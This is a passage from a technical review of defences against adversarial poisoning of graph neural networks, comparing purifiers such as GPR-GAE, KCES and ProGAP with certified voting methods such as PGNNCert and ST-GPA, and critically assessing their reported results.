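GARNET roughly halved the success of attacks on Squirrel and cut it by two fifths on Chameleon, so cleaning a heterophilous graph in advance can help. NoisyGNN, one of the two defences not in the table, did worse than no defence on both graphs, with 61.8% on Squirrel and 49.8% on Chameleon. The 2022 study has no comparable adaptive results because both of its main graphs are homophilous, with 80% and 74% of edges joining nodes of the same class.

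### Two defences from 2026

In August 2026, Xue, Li and colleagues reported in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* that ProGAP withstands adaptive attacks. ProGAP adapts an edge detector trained on one graph to clean another. They assume the attacker has full access to the detector, its adaptation to the new graph and the classifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent under what they call adaptive poisoning.

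| Network | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.7 | 45.6 | 64.8 |
| GCN-SVD | 56.7 | 45.9 | 67.4 |
| GNNGuard | 62.1 | 48.8 | 66.7 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 63.7 | 59.8 | 70.4 |
| ProGAP | 72.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 |

ProGAP leads by a wide margin, but the attacks in these tests may not have been adapted to it. The paper describes them as targeting "classical defenses" and doesn't explain how an attacker would search for edges that get past ProGAP's detector. It also gives no attack budget for this experiment. If the attacks were designed for older defences, the result is similar to passing a test on the 2022 team's set of poisoned graphs, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

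The GCN-SVD results add to the doubt. The 2022 team cut GCN-SVD's accuracy on Cora-ML below 24% by changing 2% of the edges, but in this table it still scores 67.4%, higher than the GCN, so the attack on it here must have been much weaker. GRAND scored 27.8% on Cora-ML under both poisoning and evasion, with almost no variation between runs, which looks more like failed training than a successful attack.

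*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) covers attacks on node features. It proves that, for a GCN without the ReLU step, the most damaging change to the features is the product of its size at each node, which depends only on the node's degree, and its direction, which depends only on the network's trained weights. The paper's defence, SepAT, trains the network to give stable predictions when the features shift in this direction.

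SepAT raised accuracy under the attack it was designed for from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on Pubmed. An attacker who knew about SepAT would attack differently, and Mafi and colleagues state that they did not test it against such an attacker.

Feature attacks matter for graph repair because many repair methods use features to decide which edges to trust. Of the seven defences in the 2022 study, only GCN-SVD was designed with altered features in mind. In preliminary tests it gave no considerable protection against them, even when the attack was not tailored to it.

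### How much real attackers know

A reasonable objection to these tests is that real attackers never know a defender's data, code and settings in full. Ngo and colleagues call full knowledge a strong and often unrealistic assumption, so they give their attackers the training data and labels but not the model. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* acknowledges that transferred attacks matter in practice for the same reason. For example, a fraudster with a few accounts in a payment network sees only a small part of the graph and probably none of the labels.

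Attacks also take a lot of computation on large graphs. On the full Arxiv graph, only three of the benchmark's seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. An attacker may not need to see the whole graph, however. SGA, one of the three, uses only the part around its target, and with a single change it made an undefended GCN misclassify 36.7% of the targets under poisoning.

An attacker can get past a simple defence without knowing everything about it. Similarity filters are well known, so an attacker who suspects one can choose pairs of nodes that look alike. The attacks designed for Pro-GNN also harmed several other defences, although their design used no knowledge of those defences. A fraudster can often try again and learn from which attempts succeed, but the usual experiment doesn't allow this because it uses a single poisoned graph.

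Adaptive tests are most justified when a defender expects persistent attackers. A defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should also survive one who knows less, but success against Metattack is weak evidence that it would survive either. If a defender is mainly worried about careless or automated tampering, transferred attacks may be a fair test.

Few of the repair systems have evidence of robustness against attackers who know the defence. The 2022 paper names only two defences that their own designers had tested with adaptive attacks, GCN-SVD and Soft-Median-GDC, and its attacks lowered the robustness of both further. Outside researchers ran the adaptive tests of GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN. The main results for GaSoLiNe, FocusedCleaner, STABLE, SG-GSR and Grimm come from tests against Metattack, Nettack and similar attacks, which are not adapted to these systems.

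LLM4RGNN's tuning data came from Metattack, Nettack and MinMax, and its main tests used two of those attacks, so the defender had advance knowledge of the attacker. DICE was a fairer test, but it picks its edges at random. An attacker who knew about LLM4RGNN could use a similar language model to rate how closely related pairs of papers are, then add edges only between highly rated pairs from different classes.

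## Defences that do not alternate: separate purifiers and certified voting

Most of the repair systems above use guidance from a classifier trained on the poisoned graph, and it isn't clear that they need it. Pro-GNN's joint version clearly beat its two-stage version only under lighter attacks, and LLM4RGNN rates edges without a classifier's help. Three recent systems leave most or all of the repair to a purifier, a separate model or score used only to find bad edges. Two others split the graph into parts, train a classifier on each part and take a vote, without trying to find adversarial edges. Voting this way makes it possible to prove that a small attack can't change the result.

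### Learning to undo random damage

*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* describes GPR-GAE, a network that learns to repair graphs from examples of random damage. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a clean graph and add random false edges, one and a half times as many as it had.
2. Remove a fifth of the edges, genuine and false alike.
3. Give each remaining edge a random weight, with the largest up to three times the smallest.
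4. Train the network to give high scores to all the genuine edges, including those just removed, and low scores to the false ones.

The clean graph supplies the right answers, so this training needs no class labels and no classifier.

To score an edge, GPR-GAE computes eight descriptions of each node. One uses only the node's own features, and the others reach from one to seven steps away, with learned weights that can be negative. Ordinary averaging makes two falsely linked nodes look alike, but a negative weight can cancel out the immediate neighbours so that nodes two steps away count for more. In a test on Citeseer, a version that used a two-layer GCN instead did poorly under attack.

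The repair itself runs in steps:

$$A^{(t+1)}=A^{(t)}+\alpha\big(\hat{A}^{(t)}-A^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $A^{(t)}$ holds the current edge weights, $\hat{A}^{(t)}$ the scores the network computes for them, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The experiments use $\alpha=1$, so each step replaces the weights with the scores, for up to five steps. A false edge's weight might fall from 1 to 0.4 in the first step and to 0.1 in the second, when the other false edges around it have also weakened. The classifier receives the final weights without a cut-off.

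These steps provably converge if the network always brings two damaged versions of a graph closer together. For 100 pairs of randomly damaged Cora graphs, one step reduced the distance to at most 40% of what it was. At that rate, five steps would reduce it to about 1%. The repair therefore seems to converge, but this doesn't prove that it converges to the original graph. The test also used random edges instead of an attacker's.

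The paper's own attacks were all evasion attacks, which leave the training data clean. GPR-GAE did well against these, even when the attacker knew both the classifier and the purifier. When the attacker could change half as many edges as the target nodes had, a GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 79.4% to 29.3% without the purifier, but was 61.3% with it. The purifier did not reduce accuracy on the clean graph.

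Poisoning is harder to defend against because it leaves GPR-GAE without a clean graph to learn from. If trained on a poisoned graph, the purifier would learn in step 4 to give the attacker's edges high scores, which is what went wrong with SuperGAT.

Two later papers tested GPR-GAE after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, and their results conflict. On Pubmed, *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 48.3% accuracy, barely above the GCN's 46.1%, while Xue and colleagues report 84.0%, against 70.5% for the GCN. On Cora, the two papers report 56.2% and 65.4% for GPR-GAE. The 65.4% is less impressive than it looks, because in the same tests GPR-GAE scored only 66.1% on the clean graph and 65.2% with half the edges changed. Accuracy that low and steady suggests the purifier had suppressed most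 of the graph. The two teams may have trained the purifier differently, and its value against poisoning remains unsettled.

GPR-GAE also appears unable to add edges. The published computational complexity of a repair depends on the number of existing edges, not the number of node pairs, so the method evidently reweights those edges without scoring possible new ones.

### Pruning by a bound on test error

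Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization (KCES), by Jia and colleagues, needs no clean graph. It deletes the edges whose removal would most change a quantity taken from a bound on test error.

KCES starts by averaging each node's features with its neighbours', as a GCN does, and scales each average to length 1. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the nodes into as many groups as there are classes, and these groups serve as pseudo-labels. For two nodes with scaled averages $x_i$ and $x_j$, the method computes

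$$H_{ij}=\frac{x_i^{\top}x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i^{\top}x_j)\big)}{2\pi},$$

which is 0.5 if the averages are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. With the pseudo-labels written as a list of numbers $y$, the graph kernel complexity of $N$ nodes is

$$\mathrm{GKC}=\frac{2\,y^{\top}H^{-1}y}{N}.$$

For example, suppose a graph has two nodes, each with a pseudo-label of $+1$ or $-1$. If their averages are orthogonal, the complexity is 4, whatever the labels. If the averages are similar, with $x_i^{\top}x_j=0.8$, the complexity is 2.4 when the labels agree and 11.0 when they differ. Complexity is therefore high when nodes look alike after averaging but belong to different groups, and a false edge between two classes tends to cause this.

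KCES scores each edge by the absolute change in complexity when that edge is removed. It then deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and never adds any.

The theory supports this rule less than it seems to. The test error of a very wide two-layer network is, with high probability, at most about $\sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}}$. This bound assumes the true labels, whereas KCES uses clusters computed from the poisoned graph. A bigger problem is that the score is an absolute value, so an edge that greatly lowers the complexity, and is therefore probably useful, gets the same score as one that greatly raises it. The bound for the graph without a given edge even grows with that edge's score, so it gives no reason to delete the highest-scoring edges.

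*KCES*, an earlier version of the paper (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025), argued from the theory that adversarial edges should score high. The 2026 version acknowledges that the score has no direction and relies on experiments instead. On Cora and Pubmed graphs attacked with Metattack, deleting the highest-scoring edges preserved or improved accuracy, deleting the lowest-scoring edges lowered it substantially, and deleting random edges gave results in between.

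The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a GCN trained on a graph that KCES pruned after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges.

| Graph | GCN, clean graph | GCN | Pro-GNN | GCN-Jaccard | KCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.7 | 53.1 | 63.4 | 75.3 | 83.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.5 | 57.6 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| Pubmed | 85.7 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
| Polblogs | 95.7 | 63.1 | 65.2 | – | 82.7 |

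KCES recovers nearly all the lost accuracy on the three citation graphs. Its lead over GCN-Jaccard is large only on Cora, and its exact size there is uncertain. When Jia and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 2 to 30 under the same kind of attack, accuracy stayed between 79.9% and 81.3%. This suggests that the number of clusters has little effect, but the whole range is slightly below the 83.0% in the main comparison. On Polblogs, GCN-SVD reached 81.3%, close to KCES.

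Jia and colleagues describe KCES as training-free. It selects which edges to delete without a trained classifier, but they chose the share to delete, between 10% and 90%, by accuracy on the validation nodes, which requires training a classifier for each share they try. Scoring Pubmed's edges and training for 200 epochs took 6.4 seconds, compared with more than two hours for Pro-GNN. Jia and colleagues found only limited gains when the attacker altered features, and they expect smaller benefits on heterophilous graphs.

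### A detector that moves between graphs

ProGAP, a system by Xue and colleagues, also works without a clean version of the poisoned graph. It attacks a different, large clean graph, such as Pubmed or a network of products that people buy together, and trains a detector to tell the added edges from the original ones. The detector combines the cosine similarity of the features of an edge's two nodes with a score computed from a GCN's representations of them.

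On a new graph, ProGAP keeps the detector's weights fixed and learns two prompts, short vectors that it adds to the features of nodes likely to be under attack. One prompt goes to nodes linked mainly to poorly connected nodes, and the other to nodes linked mainly to nodes that differ from their own neighbours. The detector then scores every edge, and ProGAP deletes those below a threshold, but it can't add edges.

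The separation from the classifier is incomplete because the classification loss trains the prompts. Some of the labels in that loss are pseudo-labels, but they come from a network that doesn't use the graph, so false edges can't corrupt them directly.

With a detector trained on data from a shopping network, ProGAP scored 77.7% on the citation graph Cora after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. The best of the other defences tested scored 73.7%. ProGAP scored 70.7% on Citeseer and 83.4% on Pubmed, where GPR-GAE did slightly better. When the detector was trained on Pubmed instead, removing either prompt lowered the Cora score by two to three points, while removing either half of the detector lowered it by at least eleven. Most of the protection therefore comes from the detector rather than from its adaptation to the new graph. It is doubtful whether ProGAP would withstand an attacker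 who knows about the defence, because the paper's adaptive attacks may not have targeted it.

### Counting the votes an attacker can change

A purifier that does well in such tests might still fail against a better attack. A certificate rules this out for attacks up to a certain size. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, obtain one with a system called PGNNCert. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a seemingly random number, assigns each edge to one of many parts according to the two nodes it joins. Every part contains all the nodes but only its own edges. PGNNCert trains one classifier on each part and predicts the class that gets the most votes.

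If an attacker adds or deletes an edge, only one part changes, so at most one classifier can change its vote. This works because each edge is assigned to a part independently of the other edges. Otherwise, a single false edge could move other edges into different parts and affect many classifiers.

Suppose that 100 classifiers vote on a paper, and that ties go to neural networks. In the worst case, every vote that the attacker changes moves from the winner to the runner-up:

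| Edges changed | Neural networks | Theory | Other classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 30 | 8 | Neural networks |
| 16 | 46 | 46 | 8 | Neural networks, by the tie rule |
| 17 | 45 | 47 | 8 | Theory |

No attack that changes 16 or fewer edges, anywhere in the graph, can alter this result. With 17 changes the guarantee ends, although a real attack might need many more. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the number of changes it is certain to survive is

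$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If ties went to theory in the example, $r$ would be 15. Replacing one edge with another counts as two changes.

Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test nodes whose vote is correct and guaranteed to stay the same after that many changes. The guarantee holds against every attack within the budget, including adaptive ones.

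PGNNCert also covers added nodes and altered features. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, object that its guarantee for features works only for classifying whole graphs, because in node classification every part contains every node. They also ran PGNNCert with 60 parts, and its certified accuracy against edge changes was lower than the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph. Edge changes cannot affect such a network, so a guarantee below its accuracy is of no use.

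### Why sparse graphs defeat plain partitioning

With $k$ parts, even a unanimous vote guarantees a prediction against only about $k/2$ changes, so a useful certificate needs many parts, each with enough data to train on.

Image collections can meet both requirements. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 1,000 parts still have 50 each, and Gosch and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 changed labels. Their version of the Cora-ML graph has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Dividing it into 800 parts leaves about ten edges per part, and almost every node has no neighbours. A plain vote of GCNs became less accurate than the network without a graph at only about 30 parts, which could guarantee the result against at most 15 changes.

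Splitting the labels to protect against an attacker who changes some of them has the same problem. With 80 parts, each classifier has about ten labels for seven classes. The vote's accuracy on Cora-ML was close to 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN trained on all the labels.

### Adding edges and labels inside each part

ST-GPA, the system that Gosch and colleagues propose, fills the sparse parts with synthetic data. Against structural poisoning, it works as follows:

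1. Assign each edge to a part by hashing the features of the two nodes it joins.
2. In each part, train a GCN on all the features and labels but only that part's edges.
3. Add pseudo-edges between nodes that the GCN assigns to the same class, starting with the pairs whose combined confidence is highest.
4. Train a second GCN on the enlarged part and use its predictions as that part's votes.

If the first GCN classifies three papers as theory with confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, the pairwise sums are 1.94, 1.59 and 1.55, so the first link joins the two papers classified with the highest confidence.

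The number of pseudo-edges is a multiple, usually capped at 20, of the original graph's edge count. The second GCN may therefore train on a graph much denser than the real one. Gosch and colleagues intend this density to dilute the effect of any links between classes.

Against changed labels, ST-GPA splits the labels and gives every part all the edges. It first spreads each part's few labels along the edges:

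$$S^{(i+1)}=\alpha\tilde{A}S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)Y.$$

Here $Y$ holds the known labels, $S$ holds the scores for each node and class, $\tilde{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class receive pseudo-labels. ST-GPA then trains a GCN on the enlarged set and adds the GCN's most confident predictions in the same way. Spreading labels first works better because ten labels are too few to train a good GCN. When the attacker may change both edges and labels, ST-GPA splits both and adds pseudo-edges before pseudo-labels.

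Within each part, ST-GPA in effect runs one round of alternating repair, with the usual circularity, but a false edge can do damage only in its own part. Its computation there depends only on that part's edges, on features and labels that the attacker can't change, and on a fixed random seed. If none of the attacker's edges falls in a part, the pseudo-edges, the classifier and the vote are exactly the same as on the clean graph. If one does, the proof already counts that vote as lost, however badly the errors multiply. The guarantee would fail if the parts shared predictions or pseudo-edges.

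### Certified accuracy and its limits

The certificates for labels are the stronger result. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA's certified accuracy was 66.5% when the attacker could change 5% of the labels and 36.2% at 10%. LabelCert, an exact method for idealised networks of infinite width, reached 68.7% and 32.6%, but it handles only very small sets of labels. ST-GPA's figure at 5% has a standard deviation of 17.8 points. On the full Cora-ML graph, with a newer type of network and 40 parts, the added labels raised certified accuracy from 20% to over 70%.

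Certified voting offers less against structural poisoning. ST-GPA raised the vote's accuracy on clean data to around 76%, while the network without a graph, which edge changes can't affect, scored 74.0% on Cora-ML. Certified accuracy starts at the clean accuracy and can only fall as the attack budget grows, so the vote can guarantee at most about two points more than the network without a graph. With 800 parts, the guarantee also can't extend beyond 400 changes, which is 5% of Cora-ML's edges and the rate at which many of the experiments in earlier sections start.

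The graph may contribute little even to those two points. Each classifier has only about ten genuine edges, so its pseudo-edges must come almost entirely from the papers' words and labels. The same procedure with no genuine edges might do nearly as well, and it would be immune to any structural attack without needing a vote. Gosch and colleagues compare ST-GPA with an ordinary network that ignores the graph, but that comparison doesn't test this possibility.

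Protection against both kinds of poisoning is even weaker on small graphs. Splitting edges and labels together allowed only about ten parts, and the vote could then hardly be guaranteed to survive even one change.

A certificate can also understate how robust a system is. Gosch and colleagues tested an ensemble of 800 classifiers with an attack designed against a single GCN, and the ensemble's accuracy stayed stable. However, the attack did not account for the vote, and no established method can optimise an attack through so many separate training runs. The true robustness of ST-GPA therefore lies between its certificate and this result.

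ST-GPA relies on homophily, because its pseudo-edges link nodes of the same predicted class. On artificial graphs, the certificates became useful when at least 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and strong above 70%. Running time is another constraint. With as many pseudo-edges as original edges, processing one part took 1.9 seconds on Cora-ML and 68 seconds on the full Arxiv graph. Processing 800 parts in sequence would take 25 minutes on Cora-ML and 15 hours on Arxiv, and the denser graphs used in most of the experiments take longer.

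A defender who has only the poisoned graph can still use the theorem, because it applies in both directions. If a vote on the received graph is certain to survive 16 changes, and the attacker made at most 16, the vote on the original graph would have been the same. The defender has to assume a limit on the number of changes but doesn't need to know which edges are false.

The certificate also doesn't show whether any particular edge is forged, so it would not help an investigator looking for forged transactions. ST-GPA deletes no edges, and the pseudo-edges it adds are not meant to represent real citations. The vote on a paper's class can be certified to survive 100 changes even if several of the paper's citations are forged or the winning class is wrong.
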